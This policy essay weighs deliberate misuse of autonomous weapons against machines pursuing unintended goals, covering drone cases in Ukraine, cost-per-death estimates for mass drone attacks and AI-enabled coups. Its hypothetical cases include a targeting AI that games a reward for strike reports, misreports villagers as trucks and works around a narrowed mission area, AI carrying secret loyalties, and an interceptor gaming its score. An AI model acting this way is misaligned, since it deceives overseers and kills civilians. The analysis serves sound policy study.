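# Deliberate misuse or machines with their own goals: which should autonomous weapons policy put first?

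## What autonomous weapons are, and three ways they do harm

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. Governments that want rules for such weapons have to decide whether to put first the danger that people will use them to murder, terrorise or seize power, or the danger that the machines will come to pursue goals nobody gave them. The choice matters because a safeguard against one danger may do little about the other.

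### How the weapons work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, sensors measure such things as heat, light, movement, shape, weight or radio signals. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, a stored general description of the kind of thing its users want to attack. A profile for a type of military vehicle might combine its outline, infrared signature and usual speed. When the readings match the profile, the weapon applies force without further human action.

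This matching process doesn't require artificial intelligence. A landmine works the same way, with pressure as the sensor reading and a certain weight as the profile. So does a warship's automatic gun that fires on incoming missiles, using radar and a computer to do the matching. Because the hardware varies so much, *Target profiles* (2020), from the disarmament group Article 36, proposed defining the subject by the matching process rather than the weapon's physical form.

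People often call the match a "decision" by the weapon. The ICRC resists the word, arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The disagreement is partly about language, but it draws attention to an unusual feature of autonomous weapons. The user decides on a class of things to attack, but does not choose, and probably will not know, which member of that class the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

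Users therefore direct the weapon mostly through its mission parameters, the limits they set on target types, area, duration and number of attacks. The ICRC interprets international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) as requiring a commander to judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. This is hard when a target's legal status depends on something other than its appearance. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians; the bus looks the same to a sensor throughout.

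Drones best show the difference between autonomous weapons and other weapons, because three drones that look alike from the ground can divide the work between person and software quite differently.

| Type of drone | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | If jamming cuts the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | The operator, from live video | The operator | The operator can no longer guide the attack |
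| Locks on to a chosen target | The operator, from live video | Software | The drone can still reach the target the operator picked |
| Chooses its own target | Software, by matching a target profile | Software | The drone can go on searching and attacking |

Only the drone that chooses its own target is an autonomous weapon. The ICRC expressly excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already defined, as well as software that advises a human who then decides. The last column of the table explains much of the military interest. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links heavily, and jamming them doesn't stop a drone that needs no link. The technical step from locking on to choosing can be small, because both need a camera, an onboard computer and software that recognises objects. The step is still large legally and morally, because a person no longer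 looks at the target.

### The characterisation agreed in September 2026

Diplomats discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties work by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report with draft elements of a possible agreement. The news agency AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that 128 countries backed the text. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a "lethal autonomous weapon system" as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari reproduces and analyzes the paragraph in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon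 Systems* (2026).

The important word is "capable". Before the adoption, the group's chair put an interpretation on the record, which survives in an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair explained that the word refers to what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or its designers' purpose, and that the group had considered proposals based on those criteria but not adopted them. On this reading, an army could not exclude a drone from the paragraph because its crews always keep the self-targeting mode switched off, and a navy could not exclude a gun that can kill people because its builders meant it to shoot down missiles.

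The chair also distinguished locking on to a target from choosing one. Personnel may send a weapon against a "specific group of targets" that they have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. The chair contrasted this with giving the weapon a category, such as a class of vehicle, and letting the system work out what to attack within it. A system that selects targets within a category still falls under the characterisation, and the contrast implies that a weapon sent against an identified formation does not. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had already made clear that having a human operator set the parameters of a weapon's targets is not enough to exclude the weapon from the characterisation.

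Sari thinks the agreed wording leaves much open to interpretation. Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated" components, which limited the definition to parts a weapon needs to work. A missile battery can use data from a military weather station but can fire without them, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon. The agreed phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where one sensor spots a candidate target, another node confirms it and a third fires, the combination that makes up "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next, and equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review as part of one. The chair answered that the new phrase means the same as the old, which may be right, but a future negotiator could read it either way.

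The ICRC had called the July draft of the paragraph "workable" and urged states not to narrow it. Turkey stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and the whole set of elements as creating no new legal obligations. The capability test covers a weapon regardless of who or what might later cause the harm, so the definition doesn't favour putting either deliberate misuse or machines with their own goals first.

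### What the word "autonomy" runs together

Much confusion in this field comes from using one word, "autonomous", for properties that can occur separately. One is acting without an operator's intervention, which paragraph 25 describes. A person may still supervise such a weapon. For example, a warship's automatic gun can select and fire at missiles by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A buried landmine acts without intervention or supervision, since no one watches it or can call it off, but it does not learn and has no goals of its own.

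Engineers commonly train a drone's recognition software on images before use and then freeze it, so its rules don't change between flights. A weapon could instead keep adjusting its behaviour after activation. The ICRC regards this as especially dangerous because the weapon may apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee, and it concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already unlawful. Weapons that don't learn during use can also behave unexpectedly. In a swarm, many drones respond to one another, and the group may behave in ways that nobody could predict from the rules of a single drone.

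The fear that machines will turn on people is a fear of machines with aims of their own. Here, a system has an aim if it selects and adjusts its actions to bring about some result, and tries other means when an obstacle blocks the first. It need not be conscious. The aim is the machine's own if neither its designers nor its users gave it that aim or want it to have it. Researchers use the term misalignment for the mismatch between a machine's aims and what its designers or users want. A system could acquire an aim of its own in training, before anyone deploys it, so a rule against learning during use would not by itself exclude the danger. A weapon could also adapt constantly to a changing battlefield and still pursue exactly what its users want.

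"Loss of control" is no more precise. When the ICRC warns of a loss of human control over force, it means that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, which is the case even when the weapon works properly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, surveyed how different fields use the phrase and found that in defence it can refer to an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon. They also quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition includes both behaving unpredictably and pursuing unintended goals. The phrase can therefore mean that a weapon has been seized, behaves unpredictably or pursues the wrong goal, and the remedies for these problems have little in common.

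### Whose intention does the harm follow?

It is better to sort the cases by whose intention the harm follows. Suppose a drone that chooses its own targets kills twelve villagers in a valley. If a person intended the deaths and the drone did as it was told, this is deliberate misuse. If the drone was pursuing an unwanted aim of its own and the deaths served that aim, it is autonomous goal-seeking. If neither the person nor the drone was aiming to kill the villagers, it is a malfunction.

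In the misuse version, a militia commander wants the village empty. The commander loads a profile that matches the shape and heat of a human body, draws the mission area around the houses and launches. Every component works, and the weapon kills villagers as the commander intended. The ICRC has this sort of case in mind when it warns that states, armed groups, criminals and terrorists may acquire, modify or misuse weapons that target people.

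In the malfunction version, the commander wants to destroy military trucks. The villagers are riding to market on a farm trailer, which, from above and in poor light, matches the software's truck profile closely enough to trigger an attack. The commander would cancel the strike if shown the picture. The attack results from a classification error, not from any goal of the software's own.

The goal-seeking version needs a far more capable machine than a drone that recognises trucks. The commander again wants only trucks destroyed, but the system directing the drone can plan. Its developers trained it by rewarding reports of successful strikes, and it learned to pursue those reports instead of the military result. It can tell villagers from trucks, but villagers are easier to hit, and it has found a way to report them as trucks. If the operator shrinks the mission area to protect the village,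 the system looks for a way around the new limit, whereas a drone that had mistaken a trailer for a truck would not.

Better sensors would have saved the villagers only in the case where the drone misread the trailer. Where a murderer chose the profile, or where the planning system pursued strike reports, better sensors would have made the killing more efficient. Stix and colleagues instead count misalignment as one kind of malfunction and call the rest "pure malfunctions". They separate the two because pure malfunctions could still occur even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, and that reason applies here too.

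Some cases are hard to classify by this test. If an enemy feeds a drone false signals and so sends it into the village, the deaths are misuse because the enemy intended them, even though the drone's owner will see a malfunction. People can also be responsible for deaths they did not intend. The commander who sent a truck-hunting drone over a road to market did not mean to kill anyone, but the law still requires commanders to foresee what their weapons may do, and the ICRC holds that humans remain accountable for those judgements.

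Outsiders may struggle to tell which version they are seeing. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Gerald Mako of Cambridge University points out that a weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feed. Without those records, alleged crimes are harder to verify and easier to deny, and a government that had ordered a massacre could blame the software.

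### What is in use

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for years, mostly in settings that keep the risk to civilians low. According to the ICRC, typical systems defend ships or vehicles against incoming projectiles, or attack radars and warships. Many stay fixed in one place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can stop them. Mines are the main exception, and their harm to civilians led states to restrict them and then to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines. The trend now is towards weapons that go out and look for targets, including loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

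The best-known early report of that kind concerns Libya and is disputed. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that the Tripoli government's forces had used drones and loitering munitions to pursue retreating fighters in 2020. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 among these weapons and classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. It did not document any death caused by a Kargu-2 that had picked its own target, and the manufacturer has maintained that an operator picks the target. The ICRC cites the panel as evidence of a general trend towards "offensive" autonomous weapons, and the report supports little more than that.

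There is more evidence from Ukraine, though much of it comes from a party to the war. On the Ukrainian side, software mostly takes over single tasks. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that AI helps with recognition, tracking and navigation but that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Interceptor drones that automatically bring down attacking drones may come next. Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that Ukraine had partly implemented this in some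 devices.

Official policy is less clear. According to Mako, Ukraine officially says that it fields no systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Yet Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry describes long-range drones whose computers take over from manual guidance for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment. This is locking on if an operator has already chosen the target, but it is closer to choosing if the drone picks among whatever equipment it sees.

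Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian developer, goes much further. He claims that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. Mako, who relays the claim, notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

CSIS judges in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian engineers who took apart intercepted V2Us found no components for operator control, but they found enough computing power to run recognition and decision software. In flight, the drones selected targets independently and seemed to coordinate using visual markings.

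The most detailed case is from 6 July 2026, when a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, describes these as the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine has documented. (CSIS also links the V2U to civilian casualties, so these may not have been the first to occur.) Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone was heading for a petrol station but hit a wall, and that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove from this and other wrecks that Russia lets AI pick the final target. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer, which Nvidia's dealers do not sell in Russia but resellers do supply, according to Ruberry's *Fully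 autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Its object-recognition code was unencrypted, and investigators could still read it, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

Readable code can show what a drone was looking for, but not what the people who launched it wanted. If they meant to burn a civilian petrol station with people around it, the deaths count as misuse, even though a wall determined exactly who died. If they were after a military target and the software picked the station by mistake, this was a malfunction. Goal-seeking is the least plausible explanation, since a program that recognises objects on a small onboard computer can misread a scene but has no plans of its own.

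## How people could deliberately misuse autonomous weapons

The Zaporizhzhia strike looks more like misuse because people appear to have picked the petrol station. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage say that operators sent the drone to that station and that its software chose a target only on the final stretch. According to The Insider, the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. If that account is right, the operators deliberately attacked a civilian site, unless the station was fuelling the army, and left the software to find the part most likely to explode.

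Three deaths are few compared with the number human pilots have caused with ordinary drones in the same war. To judge whether autonomy could let people with the same kind of intention kill thousands, it helps to consider each step an attacker would have to take: getting the weapons, writing the target profile, launching, and escaping blame.

### From an intention to mass death

An attacker can already buy most of the hardware in a shop. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, found that Russian units attacking civilians in the Kherson region mostly used modified consumer drones. The most visible came from the Chinese company DJI. The units had the drones even though DJI had forbidden its dealers to sell drones for combat and China had brought in export controls.

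Finished military weapons also leak. According to an article for the World Economic Forum (2022), Kargu drones reached non-state actors and were used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. This is weaker evidence of weapons reaching non-state actors than it sounds, because the forces that reportedly used the drones belonged to the UN-recognized government in Tripoli. It does show that an embargo failed to stop a delivery.

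At this stage, autonomy adds mostly software, which is easy to copy. A militia that wants to fly 500 ordinary drones at once has to find and train 500 pilots, but with autonomous drones it needs only one working program. The World Economic Forum article suggests making weapons harder to convert by leaving no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. That might stop someone from turning an army's piloted drones into autonomous weapons with new software, but it wouldn't stop someone who builds drones from parts.

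A murderer can write a target profile more easily than a lawful army can. An army needs software that can tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy and a fighter from someone surrendering. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that this need is a main reason drone warfare still depends on human pilots, and that an attacker content to kill anyone does not share it. Such an attacker needs little more than a profile that matches a human body.

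Other attackers would want to choose their victims. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he writes that the weapons could select people by clothing, language or ethnic group, or by individual faces collected from the internet. Aguirre thinks this makes people more likely to use them than other weapons of mass destruction, since attackers can tell themselves that the victims deserved it. Software that guesses ethnicity from a camera image would make many mistakes. A lawful army would have to reject it for that reason, but someone intent on ethnic murder might accept the errors.

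Autonomy removes three limits on launching an ordinary drone attack. The most obvious is that each weapon needs its own pilot. Ukrainian units already fly small groups of drones that use software from the company Swarmer to coordinate which one attacks first and when. A person still picks the target, as *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes, but one person can now direct several weapons.

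Autonomous weapons also don't need a radio link, which defenders could jam. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War explains in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet, a drone in Ukrainian service, can recognise a Russian truck and select it without any connection to its pilot. Armed groups found a cruder way to do without a link years ago. War on the Rocks describes a rebel attack on Russian bases in Syria with drones that followed preprogrammed GPS coordinates to their target. GPS coordinates are enough to hit a hangar, but to hit people who move around, an attacker needs either a pilot or software that can find them.

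Finally, no one in the chain can refuse. Aguirre lists what usually keeps one person from killing another: the technical difficulty, the fear of getting caught, the physical danger and moral aversion. A programmable weapon lowers all four, and in an army it also takes away the soldier who might balk at an atrocity. (Whether engineers should build weapons that can refuse orders is a harder question, because a weapon that refuses a bad order might also refuse a good one.)

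Autonomy's effect is most mixed at the step of escaping blame. The missing logs and video that Mako warned about would help a commander pass off a massacre as a software error. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn discussed how hard it is to attribute such attacks in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). But attribution can be hard without autonomy. The trade site DroneXL reports that US intelligence has tied an explosive drone found beside a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport to Russian military intelligence, and it calls attribution "the hard part" of such incidents. An autonomous drone can also leave evidence against its owner. The wreck in Zaporizhzhia still contained readable code, and a target profile is in effect a written description of whom or what the attacker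 wanted to hit.

### What would a hundred thousand deaths cost?

Aguirre's 2020 essay puts a price on the worst case. It imagines small drones, each meant to kill one person, that a factory could turn out for about $100 apiece. Half of them succeed, and getting them to the target doubles the cost. So:

cost per death = (price per drone × delivery factor) ÷ share of drones that kill = ($100 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = $400

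At that price, 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. Aguirre compares this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions of dollars to develop and then tens to hundreds of millions per warhead. A 100-kiloton strike on central San Francisco would kill an estimated 200,000 people. On these figures, drones cost about as much per death as a nuclear warhead and far less to develop.

If 5% of the drones in this calculation succeed instead of half, each death costs $4,000 and the total rises to $400 million. Present-day prices raise the total further. Choussat puts a small attack drone at about $500, plus about $500 for a module that lets it home in on a target after losing its link, and reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets.

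| Assumptions | Price per drone | Share that kill | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's | $100 | 50% | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| Aguirre's price, low success | $100 | 5% | 2 million | $4,000 | $400 million |
| Choussat's prices and losses | $1,000 | 25% | 400,000 | $8,000 | $800 million |
| Choussat's prices, low success | $1,000 | 5% | 2 million | $40,000 | $4 billion |

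(The third row is generous to the attacker, since it assumes that every drone that arrives kills someone.)

Nobody knows what success rate to assume, and the little evidence available conflicts. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone manufacturer has confirmed a one-off battlefield test in which ten autonomous quadcopters were set to destroy everything they encountered and two Russian soldiers died. This appears to be the test that Kokhanovskyy has described. Two deaths from ten drones would suggest a success rate of about 20%, but that figure rests on one small test and the manufacturer's word.

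The other figure comes from the governor of Kherson province, whom the UN investigators quote. In thirty days in the summer of 2024, Russian forces attacked the province with drones about 3,300 times, killing seven people and injuring 112. That is one death for roughly every 470 attacks, or about 0.2%. At that rate and Aguirre's price, 100,000 deaths would take about 47 million drones and cost more than $9 billion. The comparison is rough, because the governor's count doesn't separate attacks on people from attacks on vehicles and buildings, and many of the drones could return and fly again. Still, the rate comes from real attacks on a populated region and is far below 50%.

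The result therefore depends mainly on the price of each drone and the share of drones that kill, and the share is less certain. Aguirre's formula also treats that share as fixed, which assumes that the last drone would find a victim as easily as the first. In practice, people would run indoors after the first few explosions, several drones would chase the same person, and police or soldiers would start shooting drones down. Choussat answers that drones could lie in wait, so survivors who went out for food or medical help would be in danger for weeks. This could raise the death toll well beyond that of the first attack, but it assumes that defenders would fail to clear the city of drones in that time.

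Some of Aguirre's conclusion still holds. Most states could afford even $400 million, which is much less than a nuclear weapons programme costs, though a warhead would be cheaper for a state that already has the bomb. For a terrorist group, the number of drones might be a bigger obstacle than the money. Aguirre thought that enough drones for 100,000 deaths could plausibly fit in one shipping container. At a 5% success rate the group would need ten times as many, or two million, which are hard to build, store and launch without anyone noticing.

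The $400 also excludes development costs. An essay in Lawfare used a separate rough design to reach a similarly alarming view, and claimed that $10 million would be enough to get such weapons into production. If so, one might expect somebody to have done it by now. Aguirre thought in 2020 that a major military could develop one "within a handful of years", but no government is known to have fielded a weapon of this kind for mass killing. That could be because such weapons are harder to build than they look, or because the governments able to build them don't want to.

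### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

The argument over which of these explanations is right began with "Slaughterbots", a drama of under eight minutes that the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. Crowder (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described its opening, in which the head of a fictional company demonstrates a tiny drone on stage. The drones recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge. They soon fall into terrorists' hands, and mass killings follow around the world. *Drone Swarms*, a study published by the US government, reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. The study also quotes Russell, who helped to create the film, on its message that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

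Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected in the magazine IEEE Spectrum a few weeks later. A summary from CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, calls the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology exists but disputed the film's scenario. According to the article, as quoted by Mind Matters (2018), the film assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre rated these assumptions from questionable to "completely fanciful".

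Russell replied in the same magazine with Aguirre, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces the core of their reply. They argued that an arms race in autonomous weapons would shift power from states, which treaties and trade partly restrain, to groups that face no such limits. They also thought it plausible that the weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". On this view, it hardly matters whether a government intends to build a weapon of mass destruction. If it builds a cheap autonomous drone that can kill one soldier, anyone who gets hold of 100,000 of them has such a weapon.

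In a follow-up, which CNAS (2018) summarises, Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions respond to new technology. His description was fair, so what has happened since then is better evidence than any engineering estimate.

Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up best. No group has launched thousands of drones at a city, and none is known to have carried out a mass killing with drones that chose their own victims. As far as anyone knows, Scharre was also right that governments would not build tiny drones expressly as weapons of mass destruction. Choussat, who takes the threat very seriously, concedes that most countries have little motive to build them, because they want weapons that can tell one target from another.

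Russell and his co-authors had a stronger argument than Scharre about the supply of weapons. Scharre wrote about keeping military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but in Kherson an army hunted people with consumer-brand drones. Small attack drones have become a basic weapon of war, and both sides in Ukraine have built them in enormous numbers. As early as the spring of 2018, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) acknowledged that several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks, which send many drones at once to overwhelm a defence.

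Defences against drones can be effective, but they have limits. Jamming, guns and interceptor drones bring down a large share of drones, and in Ukraine nets now hang over miles of road. Soldiers have been finding ways around these defences. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, and a drone that makes its own decisions has no control signal to jam. Nets and guns also have to be in place before an attack, which is feasible for an army base but much less so for a whole city.

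The attackers who have done the most to terrorise civilians with small drones since 2017 were soldiers in a regular army, who flew the drones by hand. Neither side's 2017 story included such attackers.

### Drones that hunt civilians

Since July 2024, Russian drone operators on one bank of the Dnipro River have attacked people on the other. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people from the affected area, examined more than 300 videos and established the exact location of 124 of them. By May 2025 it had documented attacks in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones there between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

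The victims were walking dogs, waiting for buses and riding bicycles. In some cases the operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive. They also struck ambulances, sometimes while the crews were treating people.

The video makes this such strong evidence of intent. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, the pilots watched through the drone's camera in real time, and Telegram channels linked to the units published the recordings, often with threats. One channel had more than 50,000 followers and an official registration in Russia. Its posts announced a "red zone" in which anything that moved was a target. From the recordings, the Commission could see what each pilot had seen, and it concluded that the pilots knew they were attacking civilians.

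The Commission found that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians, and that publishing the videos was a further war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. It also found that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, because the attacks were widespread, systematic and part of an organised policy. It found that the campaign's main purpose was to spread terror, and said that it might also amount to forcible transfer, the crime of driving a population out. By October 2025 the Commission had concluded that attacks across three provinces, along more than 300 kilometres of the river, amounted to both murder and forcible transfer of population as crimes against humanity (UN News, 2025).

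Russia doesn't recognise the Commission and did not answer its questions. The Commission also looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in the province but could not corroborate them, partly because Russia gave it no access.

The toll has since grown. Short-range drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437 in Ukraine in the first half of 2026, up from 218 killed and 1,511 injured a year earlier, according to The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*, citing UN figures, reports that July was the worst month of the war for such attacks, with 111 killed and 710 wounded. In October, 68 were killed and 380 injured, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). The mission recorded fewer casualties in the Kherson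 region that month and thought a temporary local ceasefire might partly explain the drop. These monthly figures count everyone the drones killed or injured, so they don't show that each attack was deliberate, which the Commission's investigation did show for the cases it examined.

Armed groups have also taken up drones, on a smaller scale. In August 2025 a drone attack on a police helicopter in Antioquia, Colombia, killed at least twelve officers, and the government blamed guerrillas. In September a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher, Sudan, killed more than 70 people. Local rescuers blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army. In October drones carrying explosives hit a prosecutors' office in Tijuana. Mexican drug cartels have dropped bombs from drones for years. The Houthis in Yemen use long-range drones of Iranian design, so the division between what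 states and armed groups can do is less clear than it was. *Moving Targets*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that extremists may copy what they see in Ukraine, since the drones are cheap and easy to adapt, and put the attacker at little risk.

None of these attacks by armed groups is known to have involved a weapon that chose its own target.

### If human pilots can do this, how much does autonomy add?

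The evidence for deliberate misuse is therefore mostly about piloted drones. A ban on machines that select targets would not have protected the people of Kherson from them, so a sceptic can fairly object that the evidence supports controls on drones, or war crimes trials, more than it supports rules for autonomous weapons.

The objection is stronger for states than for small groups. Russia has found enough people willing to hunt civilians that refusals do not seem to have limited the campaign, and deaths from short-range drones nearly doubled in a year without software having to replace pilots. Human pilots may even have been better at it, because they recognised an ambulance, waited for car doors to open and followed people who hid under trees, which simple recognition software would do less well. Armies also kill civilians with other weapons. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's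 *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes about 30% of the 1,396 civilian deaths it recorded to short-range drones, and most of the rise in casualties to long-range weapons.

Piloted drones have not killed thousands of people in a day. Each drone needs a pilot's full attention for the whole flight, so an army can attack only as many people at once as it has free pilots. Autonomy would remove that limit, and the jamming that now protects many civilians would stop working. Autonomy would also eliminate the pilots' video, which is the basis of the legal case in Kherson. Investigators would have to infer intent from code, orders and the pattern of deaths.

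For a small group the gain in numbers would be much larger, since a cell of ten people can fly ten ordinary drones but perhaps thousands of autonomous ones. It is unclear whether such a group could ever build or buy that many. In the online discussion of Choussat's argument, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, several readers pointed out that a terrorist who wants to kill at random can drive a truck into a crowd with almost no preparation. A drone plot needs money, engineering and testing, and intelligence services are good at catching plots that involve many people and a lot of equipment. Others noted that a truck attacker usually dies or goes to prison, while someone who launches drones from a distance can attack again.

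The readers' objection seems right about the near future. Groups with modest resources have easier ways to murder, and most of those who kill at random use them. The objection is less convincing for groups like Hezbollah, which has a state sponsor and a drone programme, and faces a defended border that trucks can't easily cross. Choussat expects such groups to get autonomous drones once several armies mass-produce them, much as they now get other weapons. Another reader thought the most likely owners were weak states, which would keep swarms in reserve to deter stronger neighbours, as some states keep nuclear weapons. Those swarms might never be used, but many more governments would have a weapon that could besiege a city.

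Autonomy adds little to the harm that armies already do to civilians with piloted drones, but it could greatly increase the size of the largest attack that a state, or a group backed by one, can launch. There is good evidence of the harm from piloted drones, while the larger attacks are a forecast that depends on success rates nobody has measured at scale.

### Seizing power without soldiers

People could misuse autonomous weapons for more than murder. An autonomous army could let a leader take or keep power against the will of almost everyone else, and the absence of anyone who can refuse orders matters far more in that case than it did in Kherson.

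Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that if machines can do soldiers' work, a leader no longer needs the soldiers' consent. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to fire, officers to pass on orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup fails if enough of them stay at home. Soldiers are more likely to balk at shooting compatriots than at shooting foreigners. In August 1991, for instance, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow, but members of the elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

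Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a person or small group seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone with access to the systems during development could build in a secret loyalty, so that the machines appear to serve the government until they are told otherwise. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI so capable at planning, persuasion or hacking that the group's rivals cannot respond. Autonomous weapons are most directly relevant to the first two.

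Weapons with a secret loyalty to someone other than their official commander would be hard to tell apart from machines with goals of their own. In both cases, the commander would see weapons that had stopped obeying and were working towards something nobody in the chain of command had asked for. A secret loyalty is still deliberate misuse, because a person chose the goal, and the remedy is to find out who had access to the software.

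A fully automated coup would take far more capable AI than armies now use. A drone that recognises people can kill demonstrators, but it can't run a ministry, arrest a judge or tell which general is about to change sides. Technicians have to charge, arm and repair it, and any of them can quit. A leader who relied on drones would also face the rest of the armed forces, which may have drones of their own.

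A coup may require fewer autonomous weapons than it seems, because plotters don't need to automate a whole army. Past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions that held the capital while everyone else waited to see who would win. A few dozen loyal technicians might do the same with enough autonomous weapons to guard a palace and a broadcasting centre and make it deadly for other units to approach. The leader would then have to persuade far fewer people than past plotters did, and could choose them for their loyalty.

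Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend preventing any one person or small group from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup, and checking systems for hidden loyalties before armies rely on them. No coup of this kind has happened, so they argue from how past coups worked. Their case is stronger than the one about terrorist swarms in one respect, because a head of state can order the weapons through the normal budget, for ordinary-sounding reasons, years before anyone learns what they are for. A terrorist has to obtain them and smuggle them past a state's defences.

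## How a weapon could come to pursue goals nobody gave it

A weapon with a secret loyalty has a goal that someone planted in it. A weapon could also acquire an unwanted goal by accident, because engineers don't specify a modern AI system's aims directly. They choose a score, let the system practise in simulations, and adjust it towards whatever earned more points. The resulting system scores well, but the engineers have to infer from its behaviour what it is aiming at, if anything.

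### How an unwanted goal gets in

Sometimes the score itself is wrong. Suppose engineers train a system to command a city's interceptor drones and give it a point for every attacking drone it brings down. Interceptors hit more often at short range, so the system learns to hold them back until the attackers are above the rooftops, and the wreckage falls on houses. The system has made no error of recognition. It has found the best way to earn points, and the engineers wanted something else, a safe city. They could subtract points for damage on the ground, but only if they think of it, and the next gap in the score may be harder to foresee. (In a sense the engineers did give the system this aim, since they wrote the score, but it isn't the aim they wanted it to have.)

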